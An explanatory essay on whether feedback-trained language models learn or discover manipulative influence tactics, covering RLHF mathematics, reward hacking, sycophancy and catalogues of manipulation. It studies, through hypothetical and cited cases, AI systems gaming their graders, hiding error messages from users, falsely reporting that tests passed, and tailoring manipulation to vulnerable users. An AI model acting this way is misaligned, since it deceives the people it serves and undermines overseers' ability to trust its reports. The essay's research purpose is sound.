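# Do Feedback-Trained AI Models Discover Influence Tactics Absent from Human Data?

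## How models are trained on human feedback and why that rewards influence

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train the models in two broad stages, first on a vast body of human writing and then on human judgments of the models' answers. Feedback training is any training that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that people, or stand-ins for people, approve of. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

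Approval is useful to train on because most people find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. But a rater may approve of an answer because it is correct, or because it agrees with them, sounds confident or fails to mention a mistake. Training on approval may therefore teach a model influence tactics, which are repeatable ways of changing what a person believes, feels, does or approves of. Human writing already contains many of these tactics, from sales patter to blackmail letters, so it is not obvious whether a trained model learned its tactics from that writing or from the feedback.

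### The training pipeline

In pre-training, the developer runs the model over web pages, books and other text and adjusts it to predict what comes next. The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Given the same sentence, Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training Llama 3.1 further, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

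To get from one to the other, developers first collect demonstrations, which are good responses that people write to sample requests. The model learns to predict these responses just as it learned to predict web text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for much later work with InstructGPT, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, whose demonstrations, together with OpenAI's own prompt collection, gave them about 13,000 training prompts.

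Then came the judgments. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Asking people to rank every answer in the rest of training would have cost far too much, so the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The gap between two such numbers gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

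probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead for A means the rater should choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Disagreement between people keeps the fit from being very close. Two contractors made the same choice about 73% of the time, and the reward model correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose data it had not been trained on.

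In the last step, the model that answers prompts becomes the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels for this step. The algorithm has no information about why a response scored well, so it reinforces a confident tone that raters happened to like in the same way as a correct fact.

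Pushed far enough, a policy drifts into odd responses that the reward model overrates. Developers usually charge it for moving away from its starting point:

reward = r(answer) − β × log(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of the answer)

The weight β sets the size of the penalty. If the policy makes an answer a hundred times more likely than the starting model did, the penalty for that answer is 4.6β. Lambert notes that the penalty is large where the policy favors responses that the starting model gave a low probability, which is why the formula for the trained policy matters to any claim of novelty. The starting model, or base model, is the model as it stands before the feedback training under discussion. InstructGPT's base model had already learned from demonstrations, so it was not a raw pre-trained model.

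Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model, trained with this recipe, to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Developers have since added a great deal to the recipe. Lambert describes versions from 2026 that use specialist models to teach a single final model and include long runs of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on people's comparisons. Lambert says most RLHF work keeps the drift penalty, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as recent exceptions.

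### Paid raters and users

Annotator feedback comes from paid raters such as the InstructGPT contractors. User feedback comes from the people using a product, usually through a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Asking for a new answer or closing the window can also count as feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that companies want user feedback because it is free, satisfied users come back, and a model can learn to suit each user.

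OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it endorsed users' views even when they conflicted with the facts or sound judgment, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI thinks the new reward probably contributed, but the update combined several changes, so the episode cannot show how much of the shift the reward caused.

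The two also differ in what a model can learn about its judge. The InstructGPT contractors rated answers to prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. Such a prompt may contain clues about the customer but none about the contractor. As Williams and colleagues point out, a policy trained this way can learn only tricks that work on raters on average.

The same user may ask a chatbot for advice and then rate the reply. The user's messages may show that they are lonely, furious with a sister, or very proud of a business plan, and a stored memory of earlier chats may show more. Training can then teach the model to respond one way to people who reward comfort and another way to people who don't. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the same research, Carroll (2024) said more broadly that any information a model has about a particular user or annotator lets it exploit that person's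 vulnerabilities.

Some paid raters also write the messages that the model answers. In Anthropic's early research on Claude, raters held a conversation with the model and chose between two possible replies, so their own messages revealed information about them to the model. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Separating the two jobs might reduce sycophancy, but it makes long conversations hard to collect, because somebody has to choose a reply before the next message can be written.

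### Approval without better work

A policy does not need information about its particular judge, however, because judges share some weaknesses. The most basic is that they do not see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software by typing commands. The user compares two attempts, both of which run into an error. In the first, the error message appears on the screen. In the second, the assistant has added an instruction that keeps error messages off the screen. The user prefers the second attempt because it appears to have run without errors.

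To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched system is worth 0. Two attempts fail and cause the same damage, but only the first shows an error. The user values the first attempt at −5. Seeing no error in the second, the user thinks there is an 80% chance that nothing went wrong and values it at −1. Under the formula that links scores to choices, this user picks the second attempt 98% of the time. A reward model fitted to such choices scores hidden errors above visible ones, and the policy learns to hide errors.

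Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if raters judge only what they observe, standard RLHF favors the policy whose work looks best to them. If that policy differs from the one that does the best work, it must make its results look better than they are, waste effort on making a good impression, or both. The proof assumes an idealized rater, and Lang and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad with real ones. In their model, the problem disappears if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it, which no real rater does.

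Showing raters more would help only up to a point. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. The paper classes the gap between what is good and what people rate highly as a fundamental limit of RLHF, which better data collection can reduce but not eliminate.

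Feedback gaming means earning approval by affecting the judge instead of doing the task better. It is a case of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert describes a demonstration from Anthropic's early work, in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer came with gains on the other.

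A rising score can therefore mean that the policy has found a flaw in the reward model, such as high marks for repeating rare words, that would impress no human, or that it has found something that works on people. Only the second is an influence tactic, and researchers cannot tell them apart from the reward curve alone. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, the researcher behind RLHF, warned in a November 2026 lecture of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as models learn to game their grading.

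### How manipulation could arise

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how a system could come to manipulate people without its designers intending it. They describe manipulation along four dimensions: whether training gives the system an incentive to influence people, whether the system reliably acts on that incentive, how unaware people are of the influence, and whether it harms them. They discuss several ways language models could become manipulative, each of which would lead us to expect different things.

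The simplest explanation is imitation. Novels and web pages are full of people manipulating each other, often too subtly for a filter to remove, and a model that learns to predict such text learns to produce it when given a suitable prompt. If imitation were the only cause, a tactic would appear before any feedback training and would be most common in settings that resemble its human sources. Removing those sources from the training text should weaken the tactic, while changing the group of raters should have no effect.

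If a tactic comes from reward for approval, it should become more common as feedback training goes on, and its form should depend on who is judging. Raters who cannot run a program would reward code that looks right, while users who want reassurance would reward reassurance. If the judges could see the hidden error messages, hiding them should no longer earn reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest two possible examples of such tactics, an authoritative tone in wrong answers and emojis that play on the reader's feelings.

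Manipulation may also help a model achieve some further goal. Their example is Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances to capture territory. A model trained to win at it could learn to mislead an ally without anyone rating its messages. One would expect the tactic to appear when the model needs another person's cooperation to reach its objective, and to fade when cooperation makes no difference. Using better-informed raters would not remove the tactic, because this kind of training doesn't involve raters.

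An incentive to manipulate people does not guarantee that a model will do so. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may not act on the incentive because it had too little data or training, lacked the capacity, or settled on another strategy that worked well enough. A model that shows no manipulation after feedback training may just not have come across it. A system that optimizes over many exchanges has more opportunities to manipulate, since it can influence a person gradually in ways that no single reply could.

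More than one of these routes can contribute to the same tactic, which makes its origin hard to establish. For example, encyclopedias, textbooks and newspaper columns are written in an authoritative tone, so any pre-trained model can produce it. Raters may also mistake that tone for accuracy, in which case feedback training would spread it to answers that do not warrant it. The model would then have learned the tone from human text but use it more often because of reward. Even a steep increase after feedback training does not show where a tactic came from, because we would expect an increase whether the tactic was already in human text or new.

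When a feedback-trained model flatters, misleads or manipulates, training may have amplified a tactic that the base model already produced, recombined known tactics in a way the base model rarely or never did, or discovered one that appears neither in the human data nor in a practical number of samples from the base model.

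## What would count as a tactic absent from human data

The claim that a trained model has found a new way to influence people can mean any of four things: the wording is new, the tactic is missing from the training text, the base model cannot produce the tactic in practice, or no human is known to have used it. Any one of these can be true while the other three are false, so evidence for one does not settle the rest.

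### Four claims of novelty

New wording is the easiest kind of novelty to find and the least significant. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that her plan to sell goat-milk soap from a converted ambulance is the boldest idea it has seen all year. Probably nobody has written that sentence before, but it is flattery, which people have always used and any base model can produce.

A tactic can be missing from the training text even though people use it and its words are ordinary. For example, a market trader might respond to every low offer by pretending to mishear it, saying only "Sorry, how much?", so that embarrassed buyers raise it. If nobody has written this trick down, the training text contains no description of it. But a base model playing a trader might well produce the same words after a low offer.

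Other tactics appear in the training text, but the base model can't carry them out. A fraudster's memoir might include all forty letters of a con, and a small model trained on it could still lose track of the plan by the fifth letter. Whether a tactic counts as within a model's ability also depends on how many replies are sampled, since a researcher who reads a thousand replies will usually miss a tactic that appears in one per million. The claim that a base model "cannot" produce a tactic therefore means little without a stated sample budget. The behaviors the model can produce within that budget are its accessible support.

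Human data includes fiction, which can describe tactics that nobody has used. A novelist may describe a machine that phones every voter in a country on the same evening, each time imitating one of that voter's dead relatives. If the novel is in the training text, a base model given the first half of the chapter could write the second half, perhaps in the novelist's own words.

A model has discovered a tactic only if the tactic is missing from the human data, including contractors' demonstrations, and the base model could not practically have produced it. Whether any human has ever used the tactic is a separate historical question, but it matters for defense because people may have no name for a tactic no human has used and no habit of resisting it.

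### The problem of description

How broadly we describe a tactic can determine whether we find it in human text. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells them about real, recent crashes. This tactic is very old if we describe it as "misleading someone," but probably unprecedented if we describe it as "mentioning three particular crashes, in order of death toll, to a nervous flyer at gate 14." The first description is too broad, and the second too narrow, to help us work out where a model had learned the tactic.

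Existing catalogues of tactics do not settle the right level of detail, because they were built for different purposes. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) divides attempts to win charitable donations into 41 strategies, while *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation by language models, has 15. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) introduced PUPPET, a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) took 17 tactics from PUPPET for an interface that warns users of manipulation, and sorted them into emotional, cognitive and social pressure. The 12 people interviewed for that study found this simpler vocabulary easier to follow. Three categories may be enough for a warning label, but a novelty test that used them would almost never find anything new, since nearly every tactic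 fits one of the three.

A workable middle level of description includes the weakness a tactic exploits, the means it uses and the condition that triggers it. In the plane example, the weakness is that frightening stories make a risk seem larger than it is. The means is a selection of true reports, and the trigger is a nervous person about to board. The description omits the gate number and the order of the crashes. Two behaviors count as the same tactic if the same remedy would stop both. For example, giving the flyer the overall accident rate should weaken any selection of crashes, however the speaker words it.

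Researchers already use parts of this description. Shen and colleagues identify manipulation by how hidden the influence is, which vulnerabilities it exploits and how closely it is tailored to the person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) focuses on a single trigger. In that study, GPT-4o played a user of companion apps, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six categories. A list of tactics without their triggers would not show that these replies come just as the user tries to leave.

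Breaking a tactic into parts also helps to separate recombination from discovery. Training has only recombined what was known if it uses a familiar weakness and a familiar means with a new trigger, or if it joins two familiar means. A discovery requires a weakness or a means that is missing from both the human data and the base model's samples. Researchers should settle their descriptions before they look at what the trained model does, because afterward anyone can make an old tactic look new by adding detail.

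### Does human text already contain everything?

One could argue that discovery is impossible in principle, because human writing already covers every form of influence. The argument goes like this:

1. Every way of influencing people works on some feature of human psychology, such as fear, trust or the wish to belong.
2. People have been exploiting all of these features for thousands of years.
3. They have described or displayed every form of this influence in writing.
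4. Base models learn from that writing.
5. So feedback training cannot produce a form of influence that is absent from human data.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists ten ways one person might get another to change her plans without force or good reasons, such as charming her, doing her a small favor first, or making her doubt her own judgment. Many of the ten have everyday names, such as guilt trip, peer pressure and gaslighting, which suggests that people know them well. Models seem to use the same tactics. Smith and colleagues cite experiments in which models told only to be persuasive, and not how, used flattery, emotional appeals and false authority.

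The premise about writing is the easiest to doubt. People write down what they notice and think worth recording, and the trader who mishears low offers may have learned the trick by habit without putting it into words. People also may not have found all their own weaknesses. Carroll and colleagues note that an AI system may represent the world in categories unlike ours, so its planning might not look like planning to influence anyone, even if influence is the result. They raise this as a difficulty in detecting manipulation, but it isn't evidence that a model has found an unknown weakness.

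A more serious problem is that the argument applies a claim about broad kinds of influence to their combinations as well. People have plausibly written about every broad kind, such as frightening or flattering someone, but it follows only that a model will find no new broad kind. A five-message conversation that uses one of the 17 tactics from PUPPET in each message can take 17⁵ forms, or about 1.4 million, before we consider the topic or the listener, and no body of text contains an example of each.

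A defender of the argument can reply that a model combines familiar tactics much as it combines familiar words, so most of the 1.4 million are no more remarkable than a new sentence. That seems right, but some sequences may have an effect that their parts lack, and the base model may almost never produce them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper led by Google DeepMind researchers, hope that further work will show how mechanisms of persuasion build on each other or develop into new ones. Combinations are enough to refute the claim that human text already contains every tactic, but they count as recombination, so they do not show that discovery happens.

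Another objection is that a model has means a human speaker lacks. Many assistants can make tool calls (requests to other programs) that the user may not see. An assistant could use one to look up how a customer rated earlier bad news before wording the next piece. A deployed model can also try slightly different replies on thousands of people at once, and training can then keep whatever earned approval. El-Sayed and colleagues add that no person reviews most of what a model writes.

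These means are less foreign to human data than they first appear. A salesperson can check a customer's file in a back room, and advertisers routinely test many versions of an advertisement on large audiences. Organizations can often do what a single speaker cannot, and people have written at length about how they do it. Even in the example from Lang and colleagues, the assistant hides error messages with a command that programming manuals describe as a way to tidy the screen, so using it to win approval would be recombination. This objection doesn't rule out a means with no human precedent, but someone would still have to find one.

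Because human text is so broad, it is sensible to start by assuming that when a trained model influences somebody, the weakness it exploits and the means it uses are probably familiar. This argument does not rule out exceptions, and it is little help in predicting which familiar weaknesses and means training will combine.

### Using published taxonomies as a catalogue

Deciding whether a weakness or a means is familiar requires a list of familiar ones, and published taxonomies come closest to providing one. Google DeepMind's framework for harmful manipulation starts from the paper by El-Sayed and colleagues. They distinguish rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. They identify six mechanisms: building trust and rapport,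 seeming human, personalizing messages, deceiving, using manipulative strategies such as threats or gaslighting, and altering how choices are presented. For each mechanism, they list the model features that contribute to it, such as politeness, mirroring, flattery and sycophancy for trust and rapport.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers based a test on eight cues from this map: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, some of whom talked with Gemini 3 Pro while others read information cards. In the conversations about public policy, another language model checked every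 reply for the eight cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had told Gemini to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive.

A test like this can measure how often a model uses known tactics, but it cannot reveal an unknown one because the checker looks only for tactics on the list. The longer map has a similar limit, since El-Sayed and colleagues kept only mechanisms with clear links to persuasion in current research. They consider an exhaustive list infeasible.

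Other choices in building a catalogue also remove tactics that are hard to recognize. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), two trained raters coded 141 conversations for 50 candidate strategies. The researchers kept the strategies that could be coded reliably enough and ended up with 14 categories built from 25 of them. A category is of little use for measurement if two people cannot agree when it applies, but a tactic nobody had seen before would be among the hardest to agree on.

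The catalogues also differ from each other. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compares its own 48 strategies with an established list of 23 propaganda techniques. Twenty of the 23 have at least a partial counterpart among the 48, but many of the 48, including familiar ones such as cherry-picking and telling part of the truth, have none among the 23. Researchers also revise the categories. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) adopts a list from 2024 but splits its entry for exploiting weakness into belief coercion, authority impersonation and procedural manipulation. The same behaviour, a model impersonating an authority, would therefore fall under a broad entry in the old list and have its own entry in the new one.

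A tactic missing from the research literature is easy to mistake for a new one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) classified how models recommended sponsored and unsponsored books. The promotional tactics largely matched established frameworks, but the paper describes the ways models disparaged competing books as behaviors that existing frameworks do not address. Shopkeepers have surely long disparaged their rivals' goods, even though scholars had not included the practice in those frameworks.

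Catalogues are also a poor guide to what persuades people. In the public policy conversations, Gemini changed beliefs more than the information cards did. But Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in belief change between the version told to use manipulative cues and the version that was not, even though the first used the cues more than three times as often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, perhaps because the model used them when people were already resisting. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people talk with a chatbot about everyday problems and rate a related belief before and after. The size of the belief change had almost no correlation with the results of three existing checks for manipulative tactics (between −0.02 and 0.04).

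The results could be explained by a tactic outside the catalogues or just as well by ordinary facts and arguments, and we can't tell which from either study. A catalogue is therefore more useful for showing that a tactic is old than that it is new. If a tactic exploits the same weakness by the same means as a catalogued one, that is good evidence of a human precedent. The lack of a match is a reason to search further, in text that scholars haven't categorized and in samples from the base model.

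### Three invented cases

Suppose a coding assistant reports that all its tests passed when it never ran them. The weakness is that the user cannot easily check, the means is a false statement, and the trigger is a failed task. Contractors did this to their customers long before computers, and every catalogue that includes deception covers it, so only a very unusual detail would make it a discovery. It is amplification if the base model sometimes made such claims and feedback training made them common. It is recombination if the base model made them only in stories about dishonest workmen and the trained model makes them about its own work, as when a simulated booking assistant lies about a failed reservation.

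Suppose a user asks a financial assistant whether her savings have lost money. They have, but the assistant asks when she hopes to retire instead of answering. The reply contains nothing false, so a fact-checker would pass it, and none of Google's eight cues clearly covers it. Still, the tactic is old and common in political interviews. *Change My View?* (2026) examines replies in an online debate forum using two taxonomies, one from the research literature and one that a language model proposed and the researchers edited. Its categories include deflection, with changing the topic as an example. The trigger might be new, though. If the base model changed the subject about equally often with all users, and the trained model does so only with users who have punished bad news before, then training has combined deflection with targeting.

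The last case is harder. A customer service model starts opening its refusals with the phrase "As the week turns," and customers rate those refusals higher than identical ones without it. "As the week goes on" has no such effect, and nobody can explain why. We know the trigger and the words, but we don't know what weakness the phrase exploits, so we can't match the tactic with anything in a catalogue. This doesn't show that the tactic is new, because plenty of salespeople have a favorite line that works for reasons they can't explain.

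Researchers could narrow down why the phrase works by changing it one word at a time, trying it on different groups of customers, and asking them whether it sounds familiar. The phrase may resemble a proverb and get its authority from that resemblance, which is a very old tactic. If the base model already opened one in a thousand refusals with the phrase, and it had the same effect, then training amplified an existing tactic, even though no person knew it worked. The phrase would count as a discovery if it never appeared in a large sample of the base model's refusals, and if its effect came from a weakness that appeared neither in human data nor in anything else the base model wrote.

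## Can reward do more than amplify what a model already produces?

Suppose the customer service model opened one refusal in a thousand with "As the week turns" before any feedback training, and customers now reward it for doing so. For an idealized version of the training, an exact formula gives how common the phrase will become, based on how often the base model used it, how much extra reward it earns and how strongly the training optimizes for reward.

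### The ideal result of training with a drift penalty

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for the strength of optimization. With the drift penalty, the aim of training is then the policy with the highest average value of

reward − (1/β) × log(new probability / base probability)

The meaning of β varies between papers. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use it for the weight of the penalty, as the earlier InstructGPT formula did, so a large β keeps the model close to its starting point. From here on, β means strength, so a large β lets the model move far away.

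To find the best policy, imagine moving a sliver of probability from answer B to answer A. If A is worth more than B after the penalty, the move raises the average. But each move also makes A more expensive, because its new probability rises further above its base probability, and makes B cheaper. The moves stop paying once every answer has the same value after the penalty. Call that value c:

reward − (1/β) × log(new probability / base probability) = c

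Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

log(new probability / base probability) = β × reward − β × c

and taking exponentials of both sides gives

new probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

For each prompt, Z is a single number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It equals the average of exp(β × reward) over the base model's answers.

The phrase initially opens 0.1% of refusals, or odds of 1 to 999. If everything else the model writes earns the same reward, and β times the phrase's reward advantage is 7, training multiplies those odds by e⁷, or about 1,100. The odds become roughly 1.1 to 1, so the phrase now opens 52% of refusals. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

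| β × reward advantage | Tactic that starts at 0.1% | Tactic that starts at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 0.000005% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.002% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 33% |

Between 4 and 10, the more common tactic goes from appearing in one refusal in twenty to appearing in nearly all. A customer who used the product before and after would probably think the model had picked up a new habit, even though it had used the phrase once in a thousand refusals from the start. Li and Liu make the same point about seemingly sudden changes in behavior. The rarer tactic is still negligible at 10, even though training has made it about 22,000 times more common.

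If β is 10, an exponent of 7 requires a reward advantage of only 0.7 points. Raters with that preference would pick the reply with the phrase about two times in three, under the formula that links scores to choices. A mild preference can therefore make a tactic 500 times more common.

### Which behaviors grow

In practice, replies that share a tactic earn many different rewards, so we need a rule for averages. Let g be any feature of an answer, for example 1 if it endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for each prompt,

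average g after training − average g before training = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, measures whether two quantities tend to rise together across the base model's own answers. So training makes a behavior more common exactly when the base model's answers that show it have a higher average exponential reward weight than its answers that don't.

If p is the share of the base model's answers that show a yes-or-no behavior, the right-hand side becomes

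p × (1 − p) × (average weight with the behavior − average weight without it) / Z

When p, the model's probability of producing an output, is 0, the change is 0 however large the reward. This is the main mathematical argument for the claim that reward only amplifies. Shapira and colleagues accordingly trace sycophancy to a reward that already favors agreement, and they trace that reward to the raters' preferences.

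Because the weights are exponential, a few extreme answers can decide the outcome. Suppose honest answers always score 0, while flattering ones usually score −1 but one in a hundred is charming enough to score 5. Flattery scores −0.94 on average, and gentle training reduces it. At β = 0.5, the average weight of a flattering answer is 0.72, against 1 for an honest one. At β = 1, it is 1.85, so training increases flattery. Flattery that declines in a short trial could therefore still increase in a longer one.

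The theorem describes an ideal case in which training can set the probability of every answer separately and has found the best possible policy. Shapira and colleagues note that common algorithms are designed to approximate this if they run long enough on a flexible enough model. A real network stores what it learns in shared parameters (adjustable numbers), so changing the probability of one answer affects others. Real training also can't reward an answer that hasn't come up.

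### Reward needs a sample to work on

Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every answer fails and earns 0, the average is also 0, so no answer is above or below it and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

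In a training run of a million replies, a tactic with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each reply should appear about a thousand times. A tactic with a one-in-a-billion chance has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing at all. The formula would still raise its probability, because the ideal policy is calculated over every possible answer, but a real algorithm learns only from the answers it samples.

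*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successes are enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce a behavior. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles, so they knew exactly how often the training data contained each move. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest four times in five. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open it. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers varied how often players in the training data switched to the hammer at that point.

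Nine of 10 runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, but none of 90 runs did when it appeared in at most 1 of 232. Reinforcement learning even reduced the small probability that the base model had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. The team could calculate this number from the base model before training. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning the switch, and with about 10 it had one chance in ten. The 1-in-232 switch was rare but could still be learned, and 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as much training.

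In 138 of 210 runs, the model did not learn to switch tools for any of the nine kinds of obstacle in the test. In 53 runs it learned to switch for all nine, and in the other 19 for only some. In one run the model learned a general habit of changing tools after a failure, so its probability of switching at a particular obstacle rose by 93 percentage points even though it had never tried the alternative tool there.

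These models had at most 85 million parameters and played one kind of game, so there is no reason to expect the figure of 35 to hold for a chatbot. But if chatbots learn in a similar way, two training runs with the same recipe could differ in whether the model adopts a manipulative tactic. If a tactic earned approval from some users, the model could also start using it on kinds of users it had never tried it on.

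### Repeated rounds and small steps

The penalty is a weaker limit when developers train in rounds, using each trained model as the starting point for the next round with the same reward. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(β × reward), so after n rounds the factor is exp(n × β × reward). In the ideal case, the one-in-a-billion tactic with an exponent of 10 per round reaches a probability of 0.002% after one round, 33% after two and more than 99.9% after three.

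Developers do train in ways like this. ProRL, a recipe for long training runs that Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) examine in *The Invisible Leash*, periodically resets the model from which it measures drift. In *KARL* (2026), researchers at the software company Databricks train a search agent, then have the improved agent write questions and answers for further training. KARL's method changes the tasks as well as the starting point, so the simple formula doesn't describe the whole process.

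Repetition alone does not produce a tactic that never appears in the samples, but rewarding small steps toward it might. Suppose a con takes three moves, and the base model makes each one time in a thousand. If the moves are independent, the whole con appears once in a billion replies, and training that rewards only the finished con will almost certainly miss it. But if the first move alone gets a little approval, training can make that move common, and the whole con then appears about once in a million replies. If the second move is also rewarded, the con soon appears about once in a thousand.

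Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this on a mathematics competition problem. Their starting model solved it in 3.9% of 128 tries. Training that rewarded only the correct final answer raised the success rate to 10.2%, while partial credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. The trained model joined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the reference solution, which looks like recombination.

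Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviors with almost no probability in the base model. This experiment supports a weaker claim, because a 3.9% success rate means the behavior was far from absent. The team also tested the model after training it to avoid the correct answer, which it then never gave in 128 tries. Partial credit improved its intermediate steps, but its final success rate stayed at zero.

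*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides stronger evidence. It describes programming tasks that the starting model failed in every sampled try. After training the model with partial credit, the researchers switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. But partial credit doesn't always work. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), Prakash and Buvanesh report that on a graph search task, neither more frequent rewards nor a bonus for variety helped a model that never found a correct answer, but adding easier examples of the task did. Small steps can accumulate only if the model can achieve the early ones and they help it with the later ones.

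### What "possible" can mean

A language model assigns some probability above zero to every possible next piece of text, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, every finite text its generation rules allow also has a probability above zero. If "possible" means having any probability above zero, the base model can already produce any tactic that consists of words, and no experiment could show that training added one. Under a testable definition, "possible" has to mean reachable within a stated budget.

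Li and Liu, who introduced the term "accessible support", count limits on training and on drift from the starting model as part of the budget, along with the number of samples. They distinguish four regimes of training:

- **Demonstration-covered elicitation:** The base model already produces the behavior reliably, and training makes it steadier. Polite agreement probably belongs here.
- **Tail reweighting:** The behavior is rare but appears in a large enough sample, like the opening phrase. Reward can make it common very quickly.
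- **Barrier-crossing discovery:** The behavior depends on a chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes, like a con that runs to forty letters. Reaching it takes search, partial credit, tools or interaction as well as a reward for the finished result.
- **Unsupported:** The base model gives the behavior no probability, so reward has nothing to reinforce until developers add information or change the model. For a standard language model this is a limiting case, since its probabilities never quite reach zero.

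Elicitation and tail reweighting both count as amplification here. Li and Liu's barrier-crossing discovery would also include some recombination, such as familiar tactics used in an order the model practically never produced before.

Whether a behavior counts as rare or as behind a barrier depends on the budget, as it did for the 1-in-232 switch. Li and Liu accept this, and describe accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single correct measure. They also accept that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but credit the search, tools or interaction that accompany the reward. That distinction may matter little in practice for a chatbot that learns from its users, because every conversation is an interaction that can bring in something new.

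### Does reinforcement learning widen what models can do?

Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether reinforcement learning gives models abilities that their base models lack. Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, so a high k reveals abilities that a single try would usually miss. If training only amplifies existing abilities, the trained model should do better at pass@1, and the base model should catch up as k grows.

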